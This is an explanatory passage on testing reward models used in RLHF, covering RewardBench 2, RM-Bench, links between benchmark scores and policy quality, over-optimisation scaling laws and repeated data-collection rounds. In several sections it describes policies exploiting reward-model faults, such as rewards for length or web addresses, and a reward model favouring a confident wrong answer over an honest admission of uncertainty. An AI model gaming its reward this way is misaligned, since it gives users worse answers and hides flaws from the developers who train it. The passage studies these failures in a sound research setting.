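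A separate set of test items can expose such faults. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers tested their reward model on comparisons written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose correctly 86% of the time, but it made three mistakes with great confidence, all about honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The reward model strongly preferred the other reply, a fluent explanation of the Electoral College that gets the number of electors wrong.

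### RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

Public tests avoid annotators' habits by using answers known to be right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from chatbot users. In five areas, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and passes if it scores the only good one highest, so guessing would pass 25% of the time. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers correctly trace the word to the Greek *politikos*, but only one ends every sentence with an emoji. A program checks for the emojis, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

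The sixth area, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right colour above every wrong answer. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers, so that a policy doesn't learn to answer "red" every time.

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%, which Weng and colleagues' combined reward later passed by a point. Skywork's model scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions like the one about emojis. Malik and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5%. Those models are several generations old, so current ones may well score higher.

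*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how style affects a reward model's scores. It contains 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model cannot pass by favouring the stronger model's writing. In one item, the right answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

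Each prompt has three right and three wrong answers, which make nine comparisons. A comparison is "easy" when the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match and "hard" when the wrong answer is more elaborate. The best reward model of 2024, an earlier Skywork model, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Skywork's later model of the same size averages 92.8%, so better training data can largely correct this bias towards elaborate style.

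Researchers still use both tests, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *AdaJudge* (2026) do, but not always in the same way. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out Ties and uses 500 of the other items to develop its method, so its results cannot be compared with the 84.1%. Both tests also focus on verifiable faults, so they provide little information about which of two accurate and relevant answers a user would prefer.

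### From a test score to a better policy

*Llama 2* assumes that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better policy. Later evidence mostly supports this for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

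The results of reinforcement learning are much harder to predict from a reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised it to about the same level as DPO, which reached 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy, instead of using the finished reward model.

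Other studies also found weak or even negative relationships between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the policies trained with them. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the results of PPO training, which could be due to chance. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best reward models on RewardBench tended to produce worse policies than those ranked slightly below them.

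Accuracy measures only the order of a reward model's scores. Suppose two reward models rank four answers correctly, one with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. They are equally accurate, but with the same penalty for drift, the second would barely change the policy. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that the spread of scores among a policy's answers affects how well it learns.

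The surest test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and see whether the policy improves. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a reward model built by their company, FuturixAI, in this way. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model several times, changing only the reward. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with their reward model and to 76.9% with an answer key. A random reward added only 0.65 points. Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random, so a gain alone does not show that the reward was good.

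The researchers also tracked whether the reward's probabilities stayed accurate as the policy's answers changed. They stayed accurate on ordinary problems, but on problems that the policy mostly failed, the reward gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. Open-ended requests have no answer key to check the reward against, so people have to compare answers from the trained policies, and each test requires a training run and new judgements.

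### Over-optimisation

A reward model can do well on a fixed test and still fail in training, because optimisation favours the answers that it overrates. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study on which later work builds, used a large reward model in their place:

1. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers.
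2. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised policies against the smaller models, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. The researchers measured optimisation by the policy's drift from its starting point. They took the average of the log ratio in the drift penalty, known as the KL divergence, and called its square root d. For best-of-N, d² = log N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score then followed two curves:

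best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a gain of 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, so most of the extra computing makes the chosen answers worse. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

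Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. Some answers score highly because of random errors in the reward model, so the real gain is smaller than the gain in score. Optimisation also produces answers unlike any in the training pairs, and shortcuts such as rewarding length may no longer work on them. They think this second effect explains most of the eventual fall.

Reward models of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement, but training once on four times as many did, so extra computing could not replace extra labels.

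Over-optimisation is probably worse in practice than in the experiment, where the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent and its score defined quality. Real annotators make mistakes, which a policy can also learn to exploit.

Developers can check for over-optimisation without collecting new labels. Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores at first. Later the other model gave lower scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting faults in the model it was optimised against. The check misses any fault that both models share, such as scoring answers higher because they include web addresses.

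### What has been found since

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates judged by GPT-4 follow the same curve under DPO and similar methods as under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

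gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the drift allowed (d² in the notation above) and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels reveal nothing about the rest. The best that a policy can do is find the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly. The formula also shows how far to optimise. With little drift, the policy wastes information in the labels, while drift beyond about log(pM) brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

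The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. The peak scores rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). At that rate, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons gives about nine-tenths of the improvement of going from 3,000 to 30,000, but takes ten times the labour. The pattern held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

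For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, which may account for part of the gain. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies. Every comparison used answers from the same fixed policy, so the result describes the value of more labels of the same kind, not of labels on a newer policy's answers.

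### Repeated collection rounds

Training a policy on a reward changes its answers, and the reward model was trained on few answers like the new ones. Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by collecting comparisons in three stages. They first used answers from a model that had not yet been trained on comparisons. Next, they used a reward model to pick the best of that model's answers, usually out of 16. In the last stage, they used answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which they updated about once a week for five weeks. The table shows the accuracy of a final reward model trained on data from all three stages.

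| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

The reward model's accuracy fell as the answers improved, even though it had trained on similar ones, because good answers are harder to tell apart. To find out whether the newer data helped, the researchers trained one policy using the 44,000 original comparisons and another using about 15,000 from each stage. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy, although the amount of data was the same. The annotators' work may have improved during the project, which could explain some of the difference. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

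Meta's engineers followed a similar routine for Llama 2, collecting comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the policy. Before training each version, they gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers of a new kind. Over 14 batches, annotators increasingly judged the two answers to be nearly equal, so each label gave the reward model less information. The 33,000 hours of reading estimated earlier would average about 2,360 hours per weekly batch, or full-time work for about 59 people.

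Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of what the extra rounds are worth. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total drift d, the gains add up to

d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 3, one round gives 2.34 and four rounds give 3.17. Getting the same increase again would take sixteen rounds in total. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The falling accuracy that Anthropic reported suggests that later rounds may add less.

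More recent work also supports training on the current policy's answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge answers and used its comparisons as the reward. A judge trained on the policy's own answers led to better policies than one trained on other models' answers. It also did better than a larger model that had only been given instructions. The judge learned from problems with known solutions, so nobody had to label the new answers, and the method also worked on instruction-following tasks without such solutions. Refitting a discriminator also takes little work. But when the reward depends on human preferences, people have to compare the new answers.

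### When the preferences change

The standard for judging answers can change, as well as the answers themselves. In the most extreme case from Anthropic's work, reward models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one.

Smaller shifts are harder to notice. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim but different prompts, answers and annotators. They trained a small model on the original labels, then used it to label new pairs for training a larger model. With HelpSteer3 data, one larger model was 0.33 points more accurate than the small model on HelpSteer3's own test pairs, but 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Testing only on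 held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would have made the training look successful.

This happened even with the researchers' own remedy, which keeps the network's internal representations close to those it had before training. The remedy gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, so it helps, but the reward model still needs testing on the intended users' preferences. Reward models trained directly on human labels may perform better than these, which learned from a weaker model.

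### What carries over to the next round

Guidelines carry over best to a new round of collection, since annotators can apply the same criteria to new answers. Prompts are reusable as long as the policy still answers them badly. Once nearly all its answers to a prompt are good, comparing them adds little useful training data for the reward model.

Old comparisons remain partly useful because each label is still correct for its two answers, provided the standard hasn't changed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained each new reward model on all the preference data it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Old answers can also keep a model from losing abilities. The third version of Llama 2 learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at rhyming. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions corrected this.

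Developers can reuse trusted test items as long as they keep them out of training, but the items become less reliable if developers keep choosing reward models by the same scores. Malik and colleagues saw signs of this with the original RewardBench. Its scores matched those on RewardBench 2 less closely for publicly released reward models than for models the team had trained itself, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test. Keeping some items back for a final check reduces this risk.

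The reward model needs retraining, and its old accuracy does not apply to the new policy's answers, so developers need newly labelled held-out pairs to test it in every round. If the guidelines change, some of the old labels also become wrong. For example, if a developer decides that answers should admit uncertainty, earlier labels that favoured confident guesses would teach the reward model the opposite, and annotators would have to judge those pairs again.
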